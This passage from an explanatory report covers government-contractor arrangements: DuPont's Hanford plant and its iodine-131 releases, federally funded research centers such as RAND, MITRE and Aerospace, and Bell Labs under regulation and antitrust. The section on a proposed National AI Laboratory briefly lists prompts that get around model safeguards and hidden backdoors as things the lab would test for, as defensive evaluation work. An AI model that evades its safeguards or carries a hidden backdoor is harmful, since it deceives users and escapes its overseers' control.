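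Because of secrecy, engineers at the plant learned what to do but not why, and construction workers did not know what they were building. DuPont, Chicago and the Army agreed in 1943 that the secrecy had already harmed the speed and quality of the work. Aftergood (2014), who studies government secrecy, writes that later secret programs copied practices from the Manhattan Project, including hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

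### What went into the air, the river and the ground

DuPont checked its workers for radiation, placed monitoring stations up to about 50 miles away and opened a laboratory to test how used cooling water affected fish. According to the Army's official history, a second reason for keeping the records was that the government could use them as evidence in future lawsuits. The people living near the stations did not see the results.

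The largest releases to the air came from the chemical plants that recovered the plutonium. Workers dissolved the irradiated uranium in acid, and radioactive gases escaped through tall stacks. These gases included iodine-131, which settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, particularly in children.

Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so waiting longer before dissolving the uranium leaves much less of it. The 1943 memorandum called for a wait of two months. According to the Manhattan District, operators raised the wait from 35 to 60 days during 1945. They had presumably used the shorter wait to deliver plutonium sooner. The extra 25 days cut the remaining iodine-131 to about a ninth.

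A government-funded reconstruction decades later estimated that Hanford had released roughly 700,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 by the early 1950s. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released fewer than 30 curies of it. Most of Hanford's total escaped in 1945, when DuPont ran the site.

General Electric took over on September 1, 1946, and was responsible for some of the site's other notorious releases. In the "Green Run" of December 1949, the plant deliberately dissolved uranium that had cooled for only about 16 days, as part of a military experiment in detecting Soviet plutonium plants. This released around 8,000 curies of iodine-131, far less than the 1945 total, but without the justification of a wartime emergency. Radioactive releases to the Columbia River peaked in the late 1950s and early 1960s, after the government had built more reactors.

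Responsibility for the waste in the ground is harder to divide, because DuPont began the practice of putting it there, General Electric continued it, and the government owned the land throughout. In 1943 the parties agreed that the liquid waste was too radioactive to put into the river or the soil and that the plant would have to store it indefinitely. By 1946 the tanks were filling up. In August, DuPont's last month, workers began building trenches to drain some of the liquid into the ground. By the end of the year, under General Electric, planners wanted to know whether more of the waste could be drained the same way.

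### The lawsuits and who paid

People living downwind learned about the early releases only in 1986, when the Energy Department published about 19,000 pages of Hanford records. Starting in 1990, more than 2,000 of them sued DuPont, General Electric and later operators, mostly over thyroid disease.

By then Congress had replaced improvised promises like DuPont's with a general law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. For commercial nuclear power stations, the Act combined private insurance with a limit on liability and, originally, government money. It also let the government indemnify the contractors that ran its own nuclear sites. In 1988 Congress made that indemnity standard for Energy Department contractors and let the department fine them for breaking nuclear safety rules, so that indemnified companies still had a financial reason to follow the rules. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to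 2065.

The Hanford cases moved slowly, mainly because it was hard to prove that radiation had caused any one person's illness. A government-funded study of about 3,400 people who grew up near the site reported in 2002 that thyroid disease was no more common among those with higher estimated doses. Many residents rejected the finding and distrusted the dose estimates behind it. In a 2005 test trial of six cases, a jury awarded two people with thyroid cancer a total of about $545,000.

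The companies argued that they were not liable for work they did on the government's orders. A federal appeals court rejected this defense in 2008 and held that making plutonium at Hanford was an abnormally dangerous activity, so the operators could be liable even without proof of carelessness. The remaining cases ended in settlements by 2015.

DuPont had to answer in court for what it did in 1945, but taxpayers paid the damages and tens of millions of dollars in legal costs because the government had indemnified Hanford's operators, a protection DuPont had insisted on in 1942. The indemnity gave the injured a defendant that could certainly pay. It also meant that the cost did not fall on DuPont's shareholders or on the managers who had chosen when to dissolve the uranium, who had long since left. In the Energy Department's sample agreements for the Genesis Mission, by contrast, the recipient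 indemnifies the government.

### Another dollar at Savannah River

DuPont had promised to stay out of the bomb business after the war, and it gave up Hanford at the first reasonable opportunity. General Electric took over under essentially the same kind of contract, with its costs reimbursed, a fixed fee and similar insurance terms. It also agreed to handle compensation claims from DuPont's time. The plant kept running because the government owned it and needed only a new operator.

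DuPont's promise lasted about four years. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, asked DuPont to build a new plant to make materials for the hydrogen bomb. TIME reported that the terms were the same as at Hanford: the government would pay all costs, DuPont would hand over its patents and discoveries, and the fee would be one dollar.

Greenewalt, by now the company's president, told shareholders that DuPont had not wanted the job and had accepted only after assurances "from highest governmental sources." He had a new reason to be wary, because the government was trying to break up parts of DuPont in three antitrust cases while asking it to take on another enormous project. The *New York Times* columnist Arthur Krock pointed out that officials were attacking large companies for their size and then relying on them for work that only large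 companies could do.

The plant, at Savannah River in South Carolina, was a much longer commitment than Hanford. DuPont ran it until 1989.

### Why the arrangement worked

The Army was the only customer for DuPont's plutonium and had no other supplier, so DuPont had no commercial version to protect and there was no argument over which uses the company would allow. A frontier lab sells much the same models to the public as to the government, and it has its own views about what they should be used for.

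DuPont could also afford a fee of one dollar because it had plenty of other business. Nylon was a great commercial success, and the company already had about as much war work as it could manage. It also had a reputation with ordinary customers that a disaster or scandal would damage. Protecting that reputation probably did more to keep DuPont careful than the contract did, since the indemnity had removed most of the financial risk. A company that depended on plutonium for its income would have needed a real fee and would have had much more reason to keep the patents.

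The Chicago scientists gave the government its own source of expertise. Without them, the Army would have had to take DuPont's word on almost every technical question. Today's national laboratories still use the model of government-owned facilities run by contractors, but many of those contractors also supply the scientific expertise.

Finally, both sides expected the job to end. DuPont took on Hanford for the duration of the war, asked for nothing that would last beyond it, and could leave without stopping production. At Savannah River, DuPont again agreed to help in an emergency, but the Cold War had no expected end date and the company stayed for almost four decades.

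## How do federally funded research centers work?

The Chicago scientists gave the Army a way to check DuPont's work at Hanford. After the war the government wanted that kind of expertise permanently, for missiles, air defense and nuclear weapons, but civil service pay and hiring rules made it hard to recruit experts. It began paying private organizations, each working mainly for one agency, to employ them. Since 1967 officials have called these organizations federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs).

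### What each side gives and gets

An FFRDC has privileged access to government and company data, can use government facilities, and gets steady work, most of it without bidding. In return, it must act in the public interest, avoid organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs to its sponsor.

The ban on competing with industry makes the access possible. A missile company will not willingly show its designs to a possible rival, so an adviser that needs to see every company's designs has to give up selling missiles. It then needs another assured source of income, which the sponsor provides.

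The ban on bidding for federal contracts covers only the center, not its parent organization or the parent's other businesses. Universities, nonprofits and companies can all run centers, but the Defense Department accepts only nonprofits, according to *FFRDCs—A Primer* by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several centers.

The government is rewriting the rules for these centers as part of a general overhaul of procurement. The council in charge released a revised text in July 2025, according to *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025). The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 35* has required military contracting officers to use it since February 1, 2026. According to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), formal rulemaking was still under way in April, so the wording could change again.

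*FAR Overhaul*, the revised text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, keeps the main terms of the arrangement. Before founding a center, an agency must verify that neither its own staff nor existing contractors can meet the need effectively. It must publish its plan at least 90 days before issuing the contract, ask for comments and notify the White House science office. The head of the agency must approve the center. The agency also needs enough experts of its own to judge the center's work, even if it wants the center because it lacks expertise.

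The two sides then sign a sponsoring agreement, which sets out the center's mission, what happens to its assets if the relationship ends, and whether it may work for anyone else. The Department of Energy's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024) provides that the contract to run a department laboratory is also its sponsoring agreement.

An agreement lasts up to five years, but many relationships last for decades. Before renewing an agreement, the agency must review whether it still needs the work, whether someone else could do it, and whether the center has remained objective and cost-effective. Gallo notes that RAND has run the Air Force's study center since 1946 and that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

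Centers sometimes lose their status. More than 70 defense centers existed at some point between World War II and 1991, according to *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of Congress. Only ten remained by 1995. Most of the others kept operating without the FFRDC label, which left some of them free to compete for work.

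### Think tanks, systems engineers and laboratories

In February 2026, 12 agencies sponsored the 41 centers. The Energy Department sponsored 16 and the Defense Department 10. FFRDCs performed 17% of federally funded research and development in fiscal year 2024, up from 5% in 1953. Gallo's figures for individual centers show that the Energy Department's laboratories accounted for about two-thirds of the $31 billion. Sandia spent $4.6 billion and Los Alamos $3.9 billion.

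Study and analysis centers help officials make decisions. The best known is RAND, which began as a project inside Douglas Aircraft to advise the Army Air Forces on intercontinental warfare. Douglas had a conflict of interest because the project's advice could affect which aircraft the military bought. In 1948, with Douglas's agreement, the Air Force moved the project and its staff to a new nonprofit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Tech Trailblazers*. RAND now runs four centers. Study centers are prominent in Washington but together account for only about 3% of FFRDC spending.

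Systems engineering centers make sure equipment from many companies works together. They help write specifications, examine designs and supervise tests, but they do not manufacture the equipment. Aerospace does this for military space programs. Its center spent $1.3 billion in 2024, and MITRE's defense center spent $1.4 billion.

MITRE's origins show how few commercial companies want this job. In the 1950s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory developed SAGE, a computerized air defense network for North America. Somebody had to make the Air Force's interceptors, the Army's antiaircraft missiles and the Navy's radar ships work with it, but MIT did not want to manage such a large project indefinitely. The Air Force asked 13 companies for proposals and received only one, from RCA, which Air Force headquarters rejected (Johnson 2002, *The United States Air Force and the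 Culture of Innovation*). Other companies were discouraged because whoever took the job would have to give up bidding for production contracts. In 1958 the part of Lincoln that knew SAGE best became the core of MITRE.

Research laboratories carry out experiments and build prototypes. The 16 contractor-run Energy Department laboratories are both federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) sites. Few of the Defense Department's centers are GOCO sites. In 1995 only Lincoln Laboratory occupied much government property, and people disagreed about whether it counted as GOCO. A site can be GOCO without being an FFRDC. DuPont's Hanford plant, for example, would not have qualified as an FFRDC because its purpose was to manufacture plutonium, and an FFRDC may not manufacture in quantity unless Congress authorizes it.

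The scientists at an Energy Department laboratory work for the contractor, so federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to them. The contractor is often a company or partnership that exists only to run the laboratory. Triad National Security, which runs Los Alamos, is a partnership of the University of California, the Texas A&M system and Battelle, a nonprofit research institute. Department employees in an office at each site supervise daily operations.

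### Ramo-Wooldridge and the missile program

The Air Force learned through its missile program that it is hard to take advice from a company that also wants to sell hardware. In February 1954, a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann recommended a new group of exceptionally able scientists and engineers to direct development of an intercontinental missile. The program's scientific advisers thought no aircraft company had enough scientific depth for the job. The Air Force also lacked the expertise.

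It turned to Ramo-Wooldridge, a new company named after the engineers Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge. Most of its money came from Thompson Products, which made parts for cars, aircraft and missiles. Officials first proposed using Ramo-Wooldridge as a civilian staff, but the scientific advisers objected to the division of responsibilities. Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, said the company should either be a small group of advisers or take real responsibility for the engineering.

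In September 1954 the Air Force gave Ramo-Wooldridge responsibility for systems engineering and technical direction of the Atlas missile. The company would analyze the missile as a whole and tell the firms making its parts what to change, though those firms had their contracts with the Air Force. In exchange, Ramo-Wooldridge could not develop or produce the missile or any of its components. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the program, argued that a company with no missile to sell would be more objective.

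The ban left Ramo-Wooldridge free to manufacture other things. Its founders believed the company could not grow without manufacturing, so they went into computers, semiconductors and aircraft parts. Other companies complained that the Air Force was creating a powerful competitor that knew both the government's plans and their own designs. They withheld information from Ramo-Wooldridge where they could, which made its job harder. The company put its missile work in a separate division, Space Technology Laboratories (STL), and moved its headquarters to another site, but the complaints continued.

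The Air Force began to relax the ban after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, allowing Ramo-Wooldridge to build missile hardware for testing nose cones made by General Electric. STL later built space probes, including Pioneer 1, which NASA launched in October 1958. Competitors saw that a company supposed to give advice was winning hardware work in a new industry.

Ramo-Wooldridge also needed money for its commercial businesses. Thompson Products supplied it in return for stock, and the two companies merged on October 31, 1958, to form Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, or TRW. TRW, the parent of the Air Force's adviser, STL, could now sell hardware openly. It made STL a separate subsidiary whose board included none of TRW's directors or senior managers. STL's chairman was Jimmy Doolittle, a war hero whom the Air Force trusted. But TRW still owned STL and made a significant profit from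 it.

A House subcommittee under Chet Holifield held hearings in early 1959. The resulting House committee report acknowledged that the missile program had succeeded, but said that STL "must be converted into a nonprofit institution" to keep working for the Air Force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’—Who’s Got a Better Way?* (1961). TRW wanted to keep STL as a business. Air Force Secretary James Douglas vetoed a plan to sell STL to public investors because new private owners would also want a profit.

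Schriever resisted a conversion at first, fearing that STL's best people would leave. The Air Force asked another committee, under Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology, to study the problem. The U.S. Air Force's *Report of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee* (1960) records the committee's view that the arrangement had worked extremely well, in both missile quality and speed of development. But STL had grown far beyond the original plan, and the Air Force had encouraged or at least tolerated this growth.

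The committee thought the Air Force still needed outside experts. It recommended an adviser that would not compete with industry, even for experimental systems, which would have ruled out projects like STL's space probes. It also wanted the Air Force to build up its own expertise.

The Air Force sponsored a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, in June 1960. Some of STL's staff moved there, and Aerospace took over the space programs. At Schriever's insistence, STL kept its engineering role on the ballistic missiles, where a change would have been most disruptive.

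Critics could object to Ramo-Wooldridge without proving that it had given bad advice because, as Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out, a profit-making adviser can make an honest decision and still be accused of serving itself. If the companies it directs stop trusting it, it becomes less useful to the government. AI labs that advise the Pentagon on adopting AI have a more obvious conflict of interest, because they also sell the models.

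### How Aerospace directs other companies

Aerospace also had no contract with the companies whose work it directed. In its early years, according to Jensen's *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer*, the Air Force instead put a clause in each company's contract that required the company to attend meetings with Aerospace, answer its technical questions and accept its technical direction. If a direction changed the contract, the Air Force and Aerospace issued it as a numbered directive, because only an authorized official could commit the government to pay more.

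Aerospace also needed to see companies' trade secrets. It promised to protect them as carefully as its own, but warned that the government could require it to hand them over. A company that wanted stronger protection could negotiate a special agreement. Employees in sensitive positions had to report their outside interests regularly. Jensen thought industry had accepted these policies well, but as Aerospace's general counsel he was not a neutral witness.

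Nonprofit status made it harder for Aerospace to drift back into business, because it could not pay dividends and risked its tax exemption if it took up commercial work. In 1961 the Air Force added its own controls. It announced that it would examine the business affairs of the nonprofits it sponsored, including their salaries, almost as if they were part of the Air Force, but said this need not limit their independence on technical questions.

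A center that gets most of its income from one sponsor may still find it hard to disagree with that sponsor. In 1961 the Army wanted to remove Ellis Johnson, the director of its Operations Research Office, but Johns Hopkins University, which ran the office, refused. The Army and the university ended their contract, and the Army created a new center, the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC), with the same staff and research program but without Johnson. A senior staff member joked that RAC stood for "Relax and Cooperate."

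### The Bell Report

Some members of Congress and the General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, asked why the government could not employ the experts itself. President Kennedy ordered a review of research contracting, which David Bell, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, delivered in April 1962. The review is known as the Bell Report and has no connection with Bell Labs.

Federal spending on research and development had grown from around $100 million a year before World War II to more than $10 billion, most of which went to outside organizations. Bell and the senior officials who worked on the review thought contractors were essential and did not want to reverse this trend. But they warned that the government's own laboratories were losing competence, partly because contractors competed with them for scientists and could pay more, often with federal money.

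This also weakened the government's control over the contractors. Officials without enough technical knowledge cannot decide what research to buy or judge the results, so in practice they leave those decisions to the contractors. The Bell Report called for higher pay for federal scientists and more important work for federal laboratories. It also said that officials answerable to the President and Congress should keep deciding what work to do and how well contractors had done it.

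A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) can ease or worsen the government's shortage of people able to judge its contractors. The Aerospace Corporation gave the Air Force an informed second opinion on its suppliers. But when an Air Force engineer moved to Aerospace for a better salary, the government had one fewer person able to judge Aerospace itself.

### Audits and fees at the national laboratories

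In 1992 a Senate subcommittee complained that federal financial controls on federally funded research and development centers were an "inadequate, inconsistent patchwork" that had contributed to the waste or misuse of millions of dollars. GAO has listed Energy Department contract management as a high risk for fraud, waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s. In 2009 it narrowed the listing to major contracts and projects at the department's offices for environmental cleanup and nuclear weapons. It kept that listing in 2025, citing cost overruns and delays in construction.

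Los Alamos has had some of the worst individual failures. In 2000 two computer hard drives went missing. In 2004, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student, the laboratory shut down for seven months, at a cost of $370 million.

The Energy Department can punish a contractor by cutting its fee, part or all of which can depend on a yearly assessment. In 2014 a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed burst in an underground repository in New Mexico and released radioactive material. The department cut the Los Alamos operator's fee for that year by about 90%, to roughly $6 million. The cut was small compared with the cost of cleaning up and reopening the repository, which taxpayers paid.

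The department can also replace the contractor. It chose Triad to run Los Alamos in 2018 after health and safety failures under the previous operator. The University of California was a member of both, and reporters questioned how much would change. Few organizations have people who know how to run such a laboratory.

From fiscal year 1998 to 2009, Congress required the Energy Department to hold competitions for its laboratory contracts unless the Secretary granted a waiver. A competition took about 18 months of staff time, and each bidder spent $3 million to $5 million. In 2009, the department concluded that most new contractors had not performed better overall than the old ones. It had some reason to play down the benefits of competition, because it was announcing a policy that let it decide case by case whether to hold a competition.

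Defenders of the laboratories think the department already supervises them too closely. In 2013 three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, complained that hundreds of officials at the sites were checking decisions that scientists and managers should make. They wanted to give laboratories more freedom and punish the ones that failed, by firing the contractor if necessary, without adding rules for the others.

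The auditors and the defenders could both be right, because GAO's recent warnings are mainly about large contracts and construction projects, while the think tanks were complaining about routine decisions. An agency can spend too much effort on travel requests and too little on a failing building project.

Since 2002 the Energy Department has been moving toward a compromise in which laboratories monitor their own performance and officials examine the results. The National Academy of Public Administration, an independent advisory body, warned in 2013 that some laboratories monitored themselves better than others. It said the department needed to verify that the laboratories' monitoring would identify problems before they happened. Without that check, most of the evidence used to assess a contractor would come from the contractor itself.

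GAO reported in 2022 that the Defense Department office in charge of the FFRDC program did not receive yearly information on how well the centers performed. Individual sponsors might know whether their own center was doing good work, but the central office could not easily compare centers or find duplication.

### Mission creep

Centers also tend to take on work beyond their original purpose. MITRE started with air defense and now runs six centers, in fields including aviation, health care and the modernization of tax and benefits agencies. Together they spent about $2.4 billion in 2024. A federal sponsor requested each one, but the government had less reason to use a protected nonprofit once commercial firms could do similar work.

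The Professional Services Council, which represents those firms, argues that they can now do systems engineering as well as an FFRDC can, though its members stand to get the work. The Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders who advise the Pentagon, broadly agreed in 2016 that companies could provide most of the technical services. It still saw good reasons to use FFRDCs where conflicts of interest, confidential data or long experience mattered.

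Defenders also say that a center can keep specialists together when a company would lay them off at the end of a contract. The record on conflicts of interest is fairly good. GAO found in 2019 that all five of the Defense Department's study centers had policies and practices in line with the rules.

Congress limits the centers' growth by capping the number of staff years that the Defense Department can buy from them. Defense officials told GAO that demand was well above the cap and that they had to put off some work. The cap does not cover work for other agencies, so a center can keep growing by finding new customers. Since 1993 Congress has also barred the Defense Department from founding new FFRDCs, renewing the ban every year.

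### A National AI Laboratory

That ban does not apply to the Commerce Department, which already sponsors a small cybersecurity center run by MITRE. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes that Commerce also sponsor an FFRDC for AI. Gallo's February 2026 list includes no such center.

The laboratory would mainly develop better ways of measuring what AI models can do, so that test results predict how a model will behave in real use. It would use this work to help set technical standards. It would also look for security weaknesses, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards, hidden backdoors and leaks of sensitive data. It would test whether models give out dangerous information about biological weapons. Its staff would examine foreign models and advise on which models and chips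 might need export controls.

The Federation argues for an FFRDC largely because it would help with recruitment. The Federation reports that new PhDs joining AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. An FFRDC can pay above the cap, and the Federation expects some researchers would accept less than a company offers in return for freedom to publish and choose important problems.

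Commerce would choose an organization to run the laboratory, probably a university or nonprofit, and set its priorities through contracts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within Commerce's standards agency, would help judge the work, which is meant to satisfy the rule that a sponsor must have its own experts. But the Federation also says CAISI struggles to recruit under federal pay and hiring rules. If the new laboratory hired the best people, CAISI could end up too weak to supervise it, the problem the Bell Report described.

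The Federation describes two sizes of laboratory. A pilot with a few dozen researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full laboratory, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defense center with about 700 staff and a budget of around $130 million, or about $186,000 per employee for all expenses. An AI laboratory with the same budget would also have to buy a lot of computing power, so it could afford far fewer than 700 people at anything close to AI company salaries.

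It would also take time to set up. The Commerce Department first announced its plan for the cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the contract 17 months later. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

The laboratory could evaluate frontier models on these budgets but not train them. The Federation estimates that creating an industry-scale model from scratch costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a single model could use up the full laboratory's annual budget. Computing for tests of models that companies have trained would cost millions of dollars a year. Researchers could also train small models for experiments.

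The FFRDC rules do not prohibit a center from training a frontier model. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, builds Mars rovers, and Los Alamos spends about 30 times as much as the full AI laboratory would. It would be harder to show that existing contractors cannot meet the need effectively, as the rules require, because several companies already sell frontier models. Commerce would have a better case for a model that no company would build, such as one trained on government secrets. It would also have to ensure that the center did not use its privileged access to compete with the companies whose models it tested.

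Even an evaluation center needs access to the models. Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, but the most useful tests may require the weights, training details or an unreleased version. Aerospace could get information from missile companies because the Air Force had written that right into their contracts. The Federation's proposal relies on close cooperation with industry and gives the laboratory no comparable right. The government could add such a clause to its AI contracts, but a company could avoid it by not selling to the government.

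## How was Bell Labs governed inside a regulated monopoly?

Telephone customers paid for the civilian research at Bell Labs through their bills. Officials approved the price of telephone service, but the company decided what its scientists studied. The arrangement lasted about 60 years, during which the government sued twice to break up the company.

### The telephone company and its laboratory

AT&T was the parent company of the Bell System. Its local operating companies connected homes and offices, its Long Lines department connected cities, and its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment. In 1956 the Bell System owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Western Electric had more than 90% of the market for telecommunications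 equipment.

Bell Labs became a separate company in 1925, with AT&T and Western Electric each owning half. According to a book Western Electric (1964) produced for its new managers, the two owners divided the cost by type of work. AT&T paid for research in fields such as physics, mathematics and metallurgy, and for the engineers who worked out how the telephone network could use the results. Western Electric paid for turning designs into equipment it could manufacture cheaply.

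Bell Labs was famous for its research, but only about 12% of its technical staff worked in research, while about 70% worked on development. The transistor, a small electronic switch and amplifier, shows how the work was divided. Researchers discovered the transistor effect in 1947 while studying semiconductors. Development staff made it into a dependable component, systems engineers designed equipment around it, and Western Electric put that equipment into production.

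Bell Labs also produced information theory, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. In 1950 it had 6,000 employees. A third of them were scientists and engineers, about 1% of the U.S. total. AT&T supported broad research because nobody knew in 1925 which sciences would help the telephone business, and a company that large could probably find a use for whatever turned up. But federal investigators reported in 1934 that the Bell System used only 4,225 of the inventions covered by the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled.

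### How telephone bills paid for research

Customers' money reached Bell Labs in two ways. The operating companies paid AT&T 1% of nearly all their operating revenue for central services, and AT&T paid for the research. The operating companies also bought equipment from Western Electric, whose prices had to cover its share of the development work.

Regulators let the operating companies recover these costs under a system called rate-of-return regulation. In return for its monopoly, the company must serve everyone in its territory. The American Economic Liberties Project's *The Just and Reasonable Utility Prices for Consumers and Businesses Act* (2026) describes the same bargain for today's private electricity and gas companies. As Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* explains, the utility recovers its prudent operating costs and earns a regulated return on the capital it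 has invested, which regulators call the rate base:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (permitted rate of return × invested capital)

Suppose a telephone company has operating costs of $600 million a year and has invested $1 billion in lines, exchanges and buildings. If regulators permit a return of 8%, its allowed revenue is $600 million plus $80 million, or $680 million. Regulators then divide that revenue by the amount of service the company sells, a step that American Affairs calls "one big division problem." With 10 million customers, the average bill is $68 a year.

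If the company's share of research costs rises by $10 million and regulators accept the expense, allowed revenue rises to $690 million and each customer pays $1 more. The shareholders still get their $80 million. Research therefore cost AT&T's owners very little, much as the extra tubes in the B Reactor cost DuPont nothing.

Watzinger and colleagues cite this as a reason the Bell System had little incentive to cut research even when it lost control of its patents. The system consistently spent 2% to 3% of its total revenue on research and development from 1966 to 1982. Because revenue kept growing, Bell Labs grew too, from 6,000 people in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965.

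The formula can reward unnecessary investment, a well-known flaw that the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson set out in 1962. If the telephone company spends $100 million on a new exchange, its invested capital rises to $1.1 billion and its permitted profit to $88 million. If it can raise the $100 million at 6% a year, it pays investors $6 million and collects $8 million, so its owners gain $2 million a year even if nobody needed the exchange. The incentive disappears if regulators set the return exactly equal to the cost of capital, but they can only estimate that cost. Groundwork Collaborative says modern electricity companies have the same "well-documented incentive to overbuild."

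The Bell System also had an incentive to overpay for equipment, because AT&T owned both the manufacturer, Western Electric, and the operating companies that bought from it. If Western Electric raised the price of a switchboard, it made more profit, and the operating company had a larger investment on which to earn a return.

### What the regulators could and could not control

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had regulated interstate telephone service since 1934. State commissions regulated calls within their states, except in Texas, where city councils did. These regulators had direct power over the operating companies' accounts, prices and service, but only indirect power over Western Electric, which was not a public utility. A commission could refuse to let a telephone company charge customers for overpriced equipment, but it first had to work out what the equipment should have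 cost.

The directors of Bell Labs were executives of AT&T and Western Electric, and nobody outside the company had a comparable say over its research. A regulatory commission could ask whether the laboratory was costing telephone customers too much, but it could not tell the scientists to start or stop studying semiconductors. Federal officials, by contrast, set the research objectives at Energy Department laboratories.

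The government paid Bell Labs for the particular work it wanted. During World War II the laboratory took on around a thousand military projects, including radar, tank radios and machines for scrambling messages. It later helped develop the Nike antiaircraft missiles. The military thus came to depend on a company that other officials thought was too powerful.

### The government sues, then asks for help

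Antitrust law was the government's other means of control. In 1913 AT&T avoided a confrontation by promising the Attorney General that it would connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines and stop buying competitors. On January 14, 1949, the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolizing telephone equipment. The operating companies bought equipment from Western Electric, and the department alleged that the Bell System refused to license patents to rivals or used the licences to control them.

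The Justice Department wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted to require AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents to anyone for a reasonable fee.

Four months later, President Truman (1949) wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, about the Sandia laboratory in New Mexico, which engineered nuclear weapons. The University of California ran Sandia as part of Los Alamos and wanted to give it up. Truman hoped that Bell Labs would take over its direction, which he called "an exceptional service in the national interest." AT&T was an obvious choice because Sandia needed research and manufacturing together, and AT&T was good at both.

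Wilson met officials from the Atomic Energy Commission on May 30. According to Sandia Lab News (2019), he raised the antitrust suit as a concern and said he would prefer no profit or fee. The government was accusing his company of abusing its size, so profiting from atomic bombs would have been awkward. DuPont had reasoned similarly when it accepted a fee of one dollar for its work at Hanford.

Western Electric set up a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, to run the laboratory. The government owned the facilities and paid the staff. The staff were not Bell System employees, though some managers were on loan from Western Electric and Bell Labs. By 1964 Sandia employed about 8,000 people at Albuquerque and Livermore, California. They designed and tested the parts of nuclear weapons outside the nuclear core, including the arming and firing systems. Other contractors manufactured those parts, so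 Sandia's main products were drawings and specifications.

Furman's *Establishing the Legal Framework for the Interaction of Science, Government, and Industry* describes the no-profit, no-fee contract as unusual in American legal history. It lasted 44 years, far longer than DuPont's at Hanford. AT&T announced in May 1992 that it would not renew, according to Sandia Lab News (1993), and Martin Marietta, now part of Lockheed Martin, took over Sandia on October 1, 1993. Unlike AT&T, Martin Marietta took a fee, and Sandia National Laboratories reported that the company gave large parts of it to local communities.

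### The Defense Department intervenes

AT&T earned nothing directly from Sandia, but its defense work helped it in the antitrust case. In early 1952, with the Defense Department's support, AT&T got the suit frozen on the grounds that the country needed the company for the Korean War. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, it lobbied to have the case dropped. Attorney General Herbert Brownell instead invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury."

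AT&T sent the Justice Department a list of proposed concessions in June 1954. The only major one was to license its patents for reasonable fees. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told Attorney General Herbert Brownell that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation." In December 1955 the Justice Department agreed to negotiate along the lines AT&T had suggested.

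The two sides settled with a consent decree on January 24, 1956. According to the US District Court for the District of New Jersey's *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981), nobody had testified and the court had decided no disputed question of fact or law. In exchange for keeping Western Electric, AT&T accepted two main conditions, both tougher than those it had offered in 1954.

The decree required the Bell System to license all the patents it then held, 7,820 in total or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents, free of charge to almost anyone who applied. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents but could not refuse a licence. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already exchanged patents with the Bell System, so the decree gave them free licences only if they offered free licences in return. An American company with a licence could also buy Western Electric's manufacturing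 drawings and specifications for telephone equipment at a reasonable charge. These were important because a patent alone often lacks the detail needed to make the product well.

The other condition confined the Bell System to regulated communications. AT&T could not enter any business whose prices were not publicly regulated, and Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that the telephone companies used. Western Electric had to sell Westrex, a subsidiary that supplied sound equipment to the film industry and, according to Broadcasting, had sales of $16 million in 1955. The lawyers made exceptions for the artificial larynx, which helps people speak after throat surgery, and for all federal government work, which allowed Sandia and the missile programs to continue.

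Stanley Barnes, who signed the decree for the Justice Department, thought it would be enough to confine the Bell System to regulated markets, because regulators would hold prices down there. But in 1954 he had called licensing patents for reasonable fees "only good window dressing," because Western Electric was already too far ahead for rivals to catch up.

Investors seem to have thought AT&T did well out of the settlement. Its shares gained about 11% relative to those of other large companies in early 1954, around the time its managers met the Attorney General to discuss settling, and hardly reacted to the decree itself. A House subcommittee that investigated the settlement came to a similar view in 1959, calling the decree "devoid of merit" and blaming the Attorney General's lack of resolve and the Defense Department's lobbying.

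### What happened when the patents became free

The subcommittee judged the decree by its effect on telephones. Watzinger and colleagues used patent citations to look for effects outside telephones too. An inventor who builds on an earlier patent must cite it, even if the licence is free, so citations give a rough count of later inventions that used Bell's work.

The study compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents belonging to others, matched by year, technical field and number of citations up to 1949. From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited the two groups about equally often. In 1955 they began citing the Bell patents more. That was a year before the decree, but AT&T had already proposed licensing, and the *New York Times* reported in May 1955 that the two sides were negotiating.

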